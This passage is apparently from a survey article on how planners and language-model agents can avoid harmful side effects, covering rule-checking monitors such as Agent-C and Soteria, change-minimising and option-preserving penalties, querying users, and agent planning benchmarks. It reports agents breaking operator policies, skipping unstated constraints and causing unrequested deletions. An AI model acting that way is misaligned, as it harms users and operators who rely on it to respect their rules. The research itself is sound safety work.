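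Kamath and colleagues built a system called Agent-C that checks each proposed tool call before it runs. The developer writes rules in a formal language with terms such as "before" and "after". One rule requires the agent to identify the customer by e-mail address before looking up an order, and requires that the order exist and belong to that customer. Agent-C keeps a record of all earlier calls and their results. When the model proposes a new call, a logic program called a solver checks whether adding it to the record would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model try again. If Agent-C can access the model's internal probabilities, it can intervene while the model is still writing the call.

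The following results are for Qwen3-32B, a model with publicly available weights, on the ordinary shop tasks. AgentSpec is an earlier system that also checks written rules, and DynaGuard uses a second language model as a judge.

| Enforcement | Tasks with no rule broken | Tasks completed with no rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
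| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

DynaGuard prevented many violations, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks. With Agent-C, the agent committed fewer violations and completed more tasks, but it took about 480 seconds per task, averaged over the shop and airline tasks, compared with 333 without any enforcement. Agent-C also raised the share of tasks with no violation for stronger models, from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5. These shares cover all the tasks, including 34 in which the customer tried to get something forbidden.

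Checking calls one at a time can still leave an agent stuck, like the truck that has crossed the wrong bridge. A planner can abandon a bad route before acting on it, but an agent may already have cancelled a customer's old flight when the checker blocks the new booking. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that blocking unsafe actions does not by itself ensure that an agent completes its task safely. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) studies this problem on τ-bench by comparing a plain agent, an agent that plans first, and a planning agent whose calls must pass a policy check.

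Another problem is that blocking actions cannot enforce a requirement to do something later. A checker can stop an agent from changing a file it has not read, but it can't make the agent read the file again afterwards to confirm the change. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by checking a whole plan before the agent calls any tool.

In this system, a language model writes a plan with branches, such as "if the booking is less than 24 hours old, cancel it; otherwise, decline". Dafny, a program-verification tool, then tries to prove that every tool call meets its preconditions, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the rules. If the proof fails, the model gets an explanation and can revise the plan up to eight times. The agent then works from the plan, while a monitor checks each call and blocks any that would break a rule. After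 a block, the agent can use the plan to find another way forward.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models released in 2025 and early 2026. They also added its parts one by one for GPT-5.4-mini on 50 airline tasks:

| Set-up | Tasks completed with no rule broken | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Plan without checks | 44% | 13 |
| Plus proof of the plan | 46% | 10 |
| Plus ready-made plans for common procedures | 50% | 12 |
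| Plus monitor | 60% | 0 |

Proving the plan correct still left some rule violations, because some proofs failed and the agent did not always follow its plan. The monitor eliminated those violations. With the full system, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks and 90% of the shop tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56% and 46.5% with the best alternative for each set of tasks.

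The results were less impressive on 43 longer tasks involving files, documents and the command line. Without enforcement, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of them, but it followed every rule while completing only 11.6%. With Soteria it completed 18.6%, all within the rules. For this model, Soteria halved the cost of the longer tasks but more than doubled the cost of an airline task. The airline tasks cost more because Soteria wrote a new plan at each turn of the conversation.

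Soteria had no violations in the 207 tasks, while no other method avoided violations in more than 93% of tasks on any test. A violation meant breaking one of the formulas the researchers had written, and the monitor enforced those same formulas. The perfect score therefore shows that the monitor worked, but not that the formulas covered everything the shop or airline wanted.

Writing the formulas took a few hours for each set of tasks, with help from a language model. There were 24 for the airline, 33 for the shop and 41 for the longer tasks. While reviewing the results, He and colleagues found that some formulas did not match the policy and others were missing, and they fixed both problems. An organisation using such a system might discover a missing rule only after something had gone wrong.

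### What written rules leave out

A checker can enforce a rule only if it can determine whether the facts mentioned in the rule are true. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that something independent of the agent should enforce the rules, and considers an agent that reads a calendar and sends e-mails. A rule forbidding all e-mails after the agent has read the calendar would be easy to enforce, but it would also block harmless ones. A better rule would forbid only e-mails containing information that should be kept from the recipient, but enforcing it requires deciding, while the agent is running, which information that is.

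*MENTOR* (2026) uses a language model to translate the user's request and any free-text results from tools into a small set of labels that the rules can refer to. The check then follows fixed logic, but if the model assigns the wrong label, the check starts from a false fact.

Rules can also be broader, so that the user doesn't have to name each thing that needs protection. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan against nine general rules, including ones about irreversible actions and operations that affect many things at once. A rule about irreversible actions could protect *results* even if its owner had forgotten about it. But the rule depends on each step in the plan being correctly marked as reversible or irreversible.

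The tape rule for the example disk has similar gaps. It tests whether a file is on tape, but not whether the copy is up to date or the tape is still readable. If the tape copy of *video* is a year old, the planner may delete the current version and still obey the rule.

Two of the four plans that obey the tape rule delete *video*, which may break the colleague's web page. A user who has never heard of the page will not write a rule about it. Even the rule dont-disturb(the page works) would fail, as a longer goal would, because the action model does not list breaking the page as a possible effect of deleting *video*, so the planner would find no conflict.

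## Can a planner avoid harm that nobody mentioned?

A *dont-disturb* rule protects only what its author thought to include. Several other methods need no list of forbidden acts. They are designed to limit side effects in general, or to find out with little effort which ones the user would mind.

### Changing as little as possible

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) argues that side effects are more likely to do harm than good, because people have often arranged their surroundings the way they like them. Side effects are also similar across tasks, so a general method for avoiding them might work for many robots. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

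The simplest method is to penalise the distance between the present state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues called this "very naive", because the agent would resist every change, including other people's. On a shared computer, it might delete a report that someone else saved while the agent was working. The agent can avoid this by comparing the present state with the state that would exist if it had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may drop it. The measured distance also depends on how the program describes the world. It could describe a spinning fan as constant or as always changing.

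Classical planning assumes that only the agent changes anything, so the objection about other people's changes doesn't apply. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen and colleagues therefore begin with a planning version of the naive penalty. They count a *fluent side effect* for every fact that differs between the start and end of a plan, if that change was not specified in the goal. A plan is *fluent-preserving* if no other plan for the same goal has fewer fluent side effects.

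An ordinary planner that minimises costs can find such a plan if a program first rewrites the problem:

1. The planner's usual actions become free. When they have reached the goal, the planner takes a new action called *end*, after which it can't use them again.
2. For each fact outside the goal, the planner must then take one of two bookkeeping actions. One is free but requires the fact to be as it was at the start. The other costs 1 and requires the fact to have changed.
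3. The rewritten goal is to have accounted for every fact. The cheapest plan is therefore the one with the fewest fluent side effects.

In the disk example, we can leave disk use out of the count, since every plan has to change it, and treat "on disk" and "off disk" as a single fact. Deleting *results* then changes one fact, while the plan that compresses *logs* and deletes *video* changes two. Counting changes favours destroying the irreplaceable file over a plan that does no harm. Deleting *logs* also changes only one fact, so with 95 GB on the disk the planner might happen to choose that instead. With 96 GB, deleting *results* is the only plan with a single change. Archiving *results* before deleting it would raise the count, because the new tape copy is also a change.

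Klassen and colleagues' method also ignores how much a plan costs, so it might choose a very long plan to avoid one change. In *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026) minimise the total cost of the actions plus ω times the number of facts that have changed by the end, where ω is a weight that the user chooses. In their example, two plans for delivering two packages by truck have the same cost. Counting the changes breaks the tie in favour of the plan that leaves the truck back at its depot, which may be useful for the next job.

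They tried an exact and an approximate way of doing this. The exact way checks every fact after the planner has reached the goal, much like Klassen and colleagues' method. The approximate way adds a penalty immediately for every fact an action moves away from its starting value. This guides the search better but also penalizes temporary changes. For instance, a plan that deletes *video* and later retrieves it would be penalized even though the file ended up where it began.

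Given half an hour for each of 1,847 standard problems, the planner solved 948 when it ignored changes, 863 to 893 with the approximate method, and only 123 to 138 with the exact one. In most cases, the lowest-cost plan already changed as few facts as the plan that the new methods found. With the largest weight, the exact method found a less disruptive plan in 46 of 123 problems. In a satellite problem, it cut the number of changed facts from eight to three but raised the plan's cost from 9 to 12. The experiments measured changes rather than harm, so they don't show whether people would mind the changes that remained.

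### Protecting what others may want to do next

Whether a side effect is harmful often depends on who it affects. In one of Klassen and colleagues' examples, a robot finishes its job and keeps the screwdriver, which is convenient for the robot but a nuisance for everyone else who needs it. Amodei and colleagues had similarly argued that the aim is to avoid harming others, and that a side effect everybody likes is no problem.

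Klassen and colleagues therefore imagine that one agent carries out its plan and another then uses the same surroundings, like flatmates who take turns in a kitchen. A plan has a *goal side effect* if the second agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't reach it afterwards. The programmer supplies a list H of possible goals, each paired with the agent that might pursue it, and gives every pair a weight *w*. The score of a plan π is

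score(π) = Σ *w*(*g*, *i*), summed over the pairs (*g*, *i*) in H for which agent *i* can no longer reach goal *g* after π

A plan is *goal-preserving* if no other plan has a lower score. Each goal's weight can represent how important the goal is or how likely it is to come next. If the weights are probabilities, a goal-preserving plan is one that is most likely to leave the next agent able to achieve its goal.

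A plan may leave a person able to reach a goal, but not by their usual route. Klassen and colleagues call this a *policy side effect*, where a policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. A plan is *policy-preserving* if it disables as few of the listed policies as possible, again counted by weight. This is a stricter form of consideration because it also spares others from having to replan.

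An ordinary cost-minimising planner can produce both kinds of plan, using the same zero-cost and positive-cost bookkeeping actions. For policies, the program works backward through another agent's usual plan, by regression, to find the condition under which the rest of the plan would still succeed from each point. If any of these conditions holds when the first agent has finished, the planner can tick off that policy at zero cost. Otherwise, the policy's weight is added to the plan's cost.

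For goals, the planner copies the final state. Starting from this copy, it searches for a plan that each listed agent could follow to reach its goal, taking one agent at a time. If it finds a plan, it marks the goal as met with no penalty. If not, it adds the weight as a penalty. Planning for every listed agent as well as its own makes the search much slower.

Klassen and colleagues tested these methods on twelve small problems. In the wildlife problem, a robot truck has to reach a factory. It leaks oil onto every square it touches, and animals can't enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. The table shows this problem and two others:

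| Problem | Kind of plan | Facts changed outside the goal | Other agents' goals lost | Planning time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | ordinary | 17 | 3 | 0.5 |
| | fluent-preserving | 13 | 3 | 20.2 |
| | goal-preserving | not given | 1 | 38.0 |
| Floortile-a | ordinary | 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
| | fluent-preserving | 2 | 1 | 16.9 |
| | goal-preserving | not given | 0 | 56.4 |
| Storage-c | ordinary | 14 | 2 | 0.4 |
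| | fluent-preserving | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| | goal-preserving | not given | 0 | 16.2 |

The ordinary wildlife plan cut the animals off from all three goals. A plan that changed fewer facts did not help them, but the goal-preserving plan left two of the three goals within reach. Finding that plan took 38 seconds instead of half a second. Some of the extra time may come from the software, because the goal-preserving problems needed a different planner.

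In floortile-a, the plan that changed fewer facts did more harm. Robots paint patterns on a floor but cannot stand on painted tiles, so one robot's work can block another's way, as Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues explain in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*. The ordinary plan changed six facts beyond those the goal required and blocked nobody's goal. The fluent-preserving plan changed only two, but made one of the other robot's goals impossible. In storage-c, where hoists move crates, making fewer changes did protect the other agents. The number of changes is therefore some guide to harm, but an unreliable one.

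Planning time is a serious limit even on problems this small. When the researchers tripled the number of objects in storage-c by adding irrelevant ones, ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds. Fluent-preserving planning, including the time to rewrite the problem, went from about 8 seconds to 213, and goal-preserving planning went from about 17 to 102. A real computer may hold thousands of files irrelevant to the task.

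The programmer could protect *results* on the example disk by listing "analyse *results*" as a goal that the user may have later. The file must be on the disk to be analysed, but the user can first retrieve it from tape if there is a copy. Four of the twelve plans with one or two steps delete *results* without archiving it, and a goal-preserving planner rejects all four. It permits the other eight, including the one that only deletes *logs*. The tape rule forbade that plan, but no goal on the list needs *logs*.

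Somebody still has to think of the goal "analyse *results*", although it may be easier to list what people do with their files than every way of harming those files. Klassen and colleagues wrote their lists by hand and suggested that programs might learn them from data. If a list included every possible goal, the planner would have to search for a way to reach each one. If the list is short, the agent may even disrupt unlisted goals more than it otherwise would while protecting the listed ones.

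The method also checks later goals one at a time. If an agent leaves enough flour for either of two flatmates to bake a cake, but not for both, it has preserved both goals by this definition. The method assumes, too, that everyone else waits until the agent has finished.

A later goal may also remain possible but take more effort to reach. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a planner that estimates the expected effort of future tasks and adds it to the effort of the present one. In one example, a robot has to move a white block out of the way. The ordinary planner puts it on a blue area, which the robot then has to clear for its next task. The anticipatory planner uses slightly more effort at first to put the block somewhere it can stay.

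### Keeping options open

Similar ideas had appeared earlier in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward at each step:

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − β · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s*ₜ₊₁ is the state after the agent's action, *s*′ₜ₊₁ is a baseline state to compare it with, *d* measures the difference, and β sets how much the difference counts. With a suitable β, the agent will walk around a vase but still break eggs for an omelette.

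Different baselines cause different kinds of trouble:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent interferes with others. In a sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it. |
| The state if the agent had done nothing since the start | The agent cancels its own work. It earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back to break, as it would have done without the agent. |
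| The state if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action | The agent avoids both mistakes, but the penalty has to include delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks some time after the agent puts it on the belt. |

The measure of difference matters too. A simple one asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. Once it has broken one vase, it cannot, so breaking a hundred more adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead proposed *relative reachability*, which counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

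*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(*s*′; *x*) − R(*s*; *x*), 0), summed over all states *x* in S

In the simplest version, R(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

The example disk is small enough to work this out by hand. The file *results* can be on the disk or not, and on tape or not, which makes four conditions. The file *logs* has eight, because it can also be compressed or uncompressed. The file *video* has two, since it is always on tape. That gives 4 × 8 × 2 = 64 states, all of which the agent can reach from the start. The next table compares the three measures for five plans:

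| Plan | Facts changed | Can the user still analyse *results*? | States put out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete *results* | 1 | no | 48 of 64 |
| Delete *logs* | 1 | yes | 56 of 64 |
| Compress *logs*, delete *video* | 2 | yes | 32 of 64 |
| Archive *results*, then delete it | 2 | yes | 32 of 64 |
| Archive *logs*, then delete it | 2 | yes | 32 of 64 |

Even the three careful plans lose half the states, because the agent has no action that decompresses a file or erases a tape copy. But they lose less than any other plan of one or two steps, so relative reachability selects exactly the plans that obey the tape rule, even though nobody wrote that rule or mentioned backups.

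The measure also rates losing *logs* as worse than losing *results*, regardless of the files' value, because *logs* can be compressed and *results* can't. This gives *logs* eight possible conditions and *results* only four. Deleting either file without a tape copy leaves it stuck in one condition, which rules out seven eighths of the states for *logs* but only three quarters for *results*. The measure depends on how the programmer described the disk, a problem Amodei and colleagues warned about with their example of the fan.

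*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the states with a set of arbitrary reward functions and penalises any change in how well the agent could do on each of them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested this in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated grids based on Conway's Game of Life. They were surprised that a single random reward function was enough for the agent to complete its tasks while avoiding many side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gave the agent an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks later. The reward is designed so that the agent has no reason to interfere with changes it did not cause. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) builds on these penalties. It uses the baseline in which the agent skips only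 its last action, and penalises only changes for the worse.

These methods have seen little use beyond such grids. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that they are hard to apply to advanced agents because they require an agent to observe the state of its surroundings, which it cannot fully do in an open-ended setting. The softbot could not fully observe the internet in the 1990s either.

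### Whose options count?

The reachability and attainable-utility penalties protect the agent's own ability to do things later, which often but not always protects other people as well. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still use it but a shorter person can't.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, rewarded a learning agent according to how well others could do after it had finished. In one kitchen experiment, an agent that ignored side effects left the fridge open and spoiled the ingredients that the next cook needed. If the next cook had the same abilities as the agent, considering its own future tasks was enough to make the agent close the door. If their abilities differed, this was sometimes not enough, and the agent did better when it also considered the other cook's abilities.

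This method needs an estimate of what the others want and a weight for each of them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues discuss adding everyone's interests together or looking after whoever would be worst off. They also allow negative weights, so an agent might build a fence to stop a deer from eating the vegetables. The method can therefore make an agent considerate towards some and obstructive towards others, depending on weights that somebody has to choose.

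*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proposes a stricter rule in which acceptability to the affected party comes first and the agent pursues its own objective only within that limit. This avoids trading one person's harm against another's convenience, but someone must still decide who counts as affected.

Language-model agents may already make such distinctions without anyone setting the weights. *HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether these agents will give something up to avoid killing animals in their path. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals.

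What people can do also depends on what they know. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) gives the example of someone whose password has been changed without their knowledge. In the paper's experiments, a robot uses utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another. The quickest plan is to put everything back in the same cupboard. But a person who then looks for the dishes in their usual cupboard has to search elsewhere, and a person who looks only there never finds them. When the robot's reward took account of what the person could see, the robot returned everything to its original place, which took four extra steps.

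All three measures in the disk table miss this kind of harm. If a planner archives *results* and then deletes it, the file is still recoverable, but the user can analyse it only if they know it is on tape.

### Asking which changes are acceptable

An agent that can't work out what its user would mind can ask. Asking about everything would be tedious, so Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, looked for the few questions worth asking. They describe the world as a set of features, divided into those the agent may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The agent leaves the features it is unsure about alone until the user gives permission to change them.

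In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Others go through a closed door, and on some of these the robot has to move a box that may contain something fragile. The robot finds out which features matter by planning the same task repeatedly:

1. It first supposes that it may change every unknown feature. The best route crosses the carpet, so the carpet is worth asking about.
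2. It then supposes that the carpet is forbidden. The best route now moves a box and opens the door, so these are also worth asking about.
3. It forbids different combinations of the features it has found so far, and stops when no new ones turn up.

A third box and another door aren't in any of the best routes, so the robot doesn't need to mention them. This method finds every relevant feature, but in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with each additional one.

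If the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about *k* features, it has to choose them well. Zhang and colleagues compare each question *q* with every alternative *q*′:

regret(*q*) = max [*u*(*q*′, *c*) − *u*(*q*, *c*)], over all questions *q*′ and all sets *c* of features that the user might allow it to change

Here *u*(*q*, *c*) is the value of the best plan the robot knows is safe after hearing the answer. The robot asks the question with the smallest regret in the worst case. In 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets, their program found the best question much faster than checking every combination. A simpler method that built its question one step at a time did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but fell behind as the choice became harder.

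Asking the user can go wrong, as the example disk shows. If the planner prefers short plans, four facts are worth asking about: whether each of the three files may leave the disk, and whether *logs* may be compressed. The planner will never ask about tape, because archiving never makes a plan shorter. It may therefore ask, "May *results* leave the disk?" A user who assumes that the agent will make a backup might say yes and lose the file, while answering no rules out the sensible plan of archiving it first.

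Zhang and colleagues recognise that permission may depend on other facts. For example, a user may not mind an open door if the robot closes it before finishing its task. The agent could ask about such conditions, but there may be as many as there are states. Their follow-up paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), covers cases in which the agent has no plan that it knows to be safe. The agent then tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

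Researchers are still trying to make the questions easier to answer. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot works out which features its instructions left unclear and tells the person which they are before asking about them. The robot learned what people wanted faster than a standard method, both in simulation and with real users. But the tasks took place on a tabletop with only a few relevant features, and a robot that misjudged which ones were unclear would ask about the wrong ones.

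Language-model agents can ask questions in plain English, but they often guess instead. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes several ways of training small models to use tools. None of the resulting agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when this was unclear in new tasks. *AM-Bench* (2026) removed different kinds of information from agents' tasks. When part of the goal was missing, agents paused to ask for it in some runs. When constraints were missing or ambiguous, task completion fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. An agent has an obvious reason to ask for information it needs to continue, but it can finish a task without knowing a constraint.

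### Letting the user choose between plans

None of these methods can protect something that the planner's model leaves out. If the model has no fluent for a fact, the planner cannot count changes to that fact, preserve a goal that depends on it, or ask permission to change it. The measures in the disk table therefore all leave out the colleague's web page, which may break if the planner deletes *video*.

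*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers a robot whose model does not include the harm done by pushing a box over a rug. The robot can learn about this harm from the user's feedback, or people can change the surroundings, for example by rolling up the rug. Because feedback comes after the harm, it works well for a dirty rug, which can be cleaned, but not for a deleted file that has no copy.

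Another approach is for the planner to produce several different plans and let the user pick one before any is carried out. Nguyen and colleagues suggested this in 2012 for planners that do not fully know their users' preferences. In their paper on learned planning models, Klassen and colleagues point out that this could even prevent side effects that the planner cannot represent, because the user may know about them.

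For the example disk, the planner could offer to delete *logs*, to compress *logs* and delete *video*, or to archive *results* and then delete it. Someone who knows about the web page would avoid the second plan, even though the planner has no record of the page. The plans have to differ in ways that matter. Reversing the two steps of the second plan would give the user another plan to read but no real choice. Klassen and colleagues also warn that people won't always have time to compare plans, and an agent that handles many small tasks a day would ask them to do so often.

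## Do agents built on language models plan by search?

A classical planner tries alternatives and finishes its plan before it acts, so it can show the plan to its user. Most language-model agents also try alternatives, but usually by carrying them out, so they have no finished plan to show.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so a second program, called a harness, has to act on it. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport describes the process as a loop of Ask → Act → Report. The harness sends the model a prompt that describes the task and requests the next step. It then carries out the step in the model's reply, adds the result to a new prompt and repeats the loop. The model has no memory between calls, so each prompt must include everything relevant that has happened so far.

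Suppose a user asks such an agent to get the example disk below 90 GB. The model might first list the largest files and then try to archive *results*. If the tape drive returns an error, the error goes into the next prompt, and the model may suggest compressing *logs* instead. After compression, disk use is 91 GB, so the model suggests deleting *video*. The deletion brings disk use down to 88 GB, and the model reports that the job is done.

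This is search in the sense that the agent tries something else when a step fails. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues call a model used this way an "interactive search policy". It picks one action, receives the resulting state, and can reset and retry. They tested it in a simulator, though, and an agent working on a real disk has no equivalent reset.

In other respects the loop is unlike classical search, and it guarantees neither soundness nor completeness. The agent tests its ideas on the actual disk instead of on a description of it. In place of an explicit action model, it has short descriptions of its tools and whatever the language model learned about commands in training. It also keeps no systematic list of untried options, so it may repeat a failed step or overlook an easy one.

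In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) compared planning in advance with acting step by step. They described tasks in English but checked every action against a hidden PDDL model, and ended an attempt if an action's preconditions didn't hold. The best model, GPT-4o, solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks by planning in advance but only 40% by acting, even though an agent that acts can in principle always do at least as well by writing a complete plan and then carrying it out. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions.

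With both methods, the models rarely noticed that a task was impossible, doing so in 32 of 360 attempts. A complete planner would eventually have proved it every time. The researchers deliberately chose older models with no training in long reasoning, so these scores are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

### Tree search over tool calls

Developers can add an explicit search to the loop. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) treats the classic search algorithms as templates, in which language-model calls propose the next steps and evaluate them. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, built such a system for websites:

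1. The program takes the most promising page from a list of pages waiting to be explored.
2. A model looks at screenshots and estimates, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to completing the task. This estimate does the job of a heuristic.
3. The model suggests 20 next actions. The program tries the five most common ones and adds the resulting pages to the list.
4. The program goes back and repeats these steps until an estimate is high enough or it has examined 20 pages. It then returns to the best page it found.

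On 910 web tasks, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4%.

The difficulty is going back to an earlier state. A program can return to an earlier page by restarting and repeating its clicks, but this doesn't cancel an order or restore a deleted record. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates safe actions, such as scrolling, from destructive ones, which change stored data. Before a click, it treats most buttons as possibly destructive and links as safe. After the click, it checks whether the browser sent a request that normally changes data on the server. The search puts off destructive actions, and after taking one, it discards all earlier states and starts a new search tree from the current page.

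WebOperator, using GPT-4o, completed 54.6% of WebArena, a standard set of web tasks. But its rules do more to protect the search than the user. Posting a comment and deleting a customer's record both count as destructive, and the agent may do either if that looks like the best way to finish the task.

In Li, Cheng and colleagues' *TreeFlex* (2026), the model itself chooses where to search next. The harness saves the agent's progress at intervals, with a short summary of each saved state. The model reads all the summaries, picks a state to return to and writes an instruction for what to try there. In programming tasks, the harness also restores a snapshot of the code, which undoes the agent's later edits. After training for each method, a small model correctly answered 48.8% of a set of difficult research questions with TreeFlex and 41.5% in the ordinary loop.

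### Search within the model's reasoning

Li and colleagues trained their model by reinforcement learning, which developers also use to teach models to reason at length before answering. The model attempts the same task several times, and each complete attempt *i* gets a score *R*ᵢ of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The training program then computes

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

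and makes the text of an attempt more likely if *A*ᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Li and colleagues also subtract penalties for mistakes such as malformed tool calls.

In the programming tasks, an attempt succeeds if it passes a set of hidden tests. Like a STRIPS goal, the tests cover only what someone thought to specify, so an attempt that passes them but also deletes an unrelated file gets the same score as one that leaves the file alone.

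Training of this kind can produce something like search. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this mathematically, using an agent that must find a goal at the end of one branch of a tree whose shape it doesn't know in advance. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of search in Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers gave the model block-stacking problems and counted the tokens, or pieces of words, in its reasoning. When it succeeded, it used about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. In summaries of its reasoning, the model listed the blocks above each target and removed them in order.

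Bohnet and colleagues conclude that the model simulates the plan step by step. Their results are good evidence that it tracks the effects of actions, but weaker evidence that it compares alternatives. In most of these problems no two target blocks shared a tower, so the model could clear each tower separately and never had to backtrack. When the researchers put two targets in each tower, its valid plans were about 25–35% longer than necessary.

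Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, found a similar split in open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger size and longer reasoning helped the models judge whether an action was possible and what it would change, but did little to help them work out which facts could ever become true or which must become true at some point in every plan. The researchers also had the models keep files of unexplored states, visited states and dead ends, as a search program would. Seven of the eight models that could use these files were no more accurate overall than with ordinary reasoning.

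### Handing the search to a planner

A third design leaves the search to a classical planner and uses the language model for the parts that need language. *Agent+P* (Ma, Xiao and Ye, 2025) does this for agents that operate Android apps. The system analyses an app's code to map its screens and the taps that lead from one to another. A language model picks the screen that matches the user's request, and a planner finds the shortest path to it. The system then translates the path into English instructions for the agent and corrects the map whenever a tap leads somewhere unexpected.

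Ma and colleagues tested four agents on tasks from the apps that had caused such agents the most trouble:

| Agent | Success alone | Success with Agent+P | Steps alone | Steps with Agent+P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroidRun | 15.9% | 28.4% | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| MobileUse | 9.1% | 11.4% | 20.5 | 19.6 |
| T3A | 24.3% | 38.6% | 17.9 | 13.4 |
| OpenAI's computer-using agent | 58.1% | 62.8% | 22.4 | 12.6 |

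DroidRun took more steps with the planner because without it, the agent had failed early on the harder tasks. In a separate test, the agents had to find each app's privacy policy. The planner raised the success rate of OpenAI's agent from 60% to 100%. DroidRun's success rate stayed at 60%, but it took 38% fewer steps.

The planner guarantees a shortest path only if the map is right, and pop-ups or missing screens can make the map wrong. The map also records nothing except which screen the app is showing, so if one tap opens the right screen and another opens it but also deletes a calendar entry, the planner treats them as equally good.

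A language model can also write the action model. In Zhu, Singh and colleagues' *Language Models Can Infer Action Semantics for Symbolic Planners from Environment Feedback* (2024), a language model predicts the preconditions and effects of each action, and a planner uses these predictions to search for a plan. A simulator runs the plan, and the language model uses the error messages to correct its predictions. This method solved every test problem in seven domains, while the best language model planning alone solved 36.4% on average. Because the method learns by making mistakes, it is better suited to a simulator than to a computer where those mistakes could damage someone's files.

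Stronger models tend to gain less from such help, but some still gain a lot. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that GPT-5.4 did much better when agents wrote PDDL for a planner, solving every problem in three of four sets and over 90% in the fourth. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% either way. In *Planning in the LLM Era* (2026), Katz, Kokel and colleagues argue for using language models to write planners, which can then run with little further use of a model. They expect this to be cheaper and more reliable.

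### Planning scores of recent models

As recently as 2024, a paper could carry the title *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (LRMs are large reasoning models). That verdict is now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new PDDL problems from eight competition domains and checked every plan with a validation program. They also replaced all the names with random strings, to see how much the models relied on the meaning of words:

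| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The last three are classical planners, which had half an hour per problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from 2026, solved more of the ordinary problems than any of them overall, but not in every domain. It solved all 45 problems in one domain, where Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but 16 in another, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Some of the models' plans had more than 200 steps. The models needed large clusters of specialised chips, while the planners often needed a single processor for a few seconds.

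The choice of problems can also favour the models. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 96 problems in two domains, while Fast Downward solved 20 within the five-minute limit. The researchers had chosen problems to strain classical planners.

Despite these scores, language models lack the guarantees of a classical planner. Corrêa and colleagues could discard invalid plans because they had a correct action model to check them against, but an agent working on somebody's computer usually has no such model.

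### Differences that matter to the user

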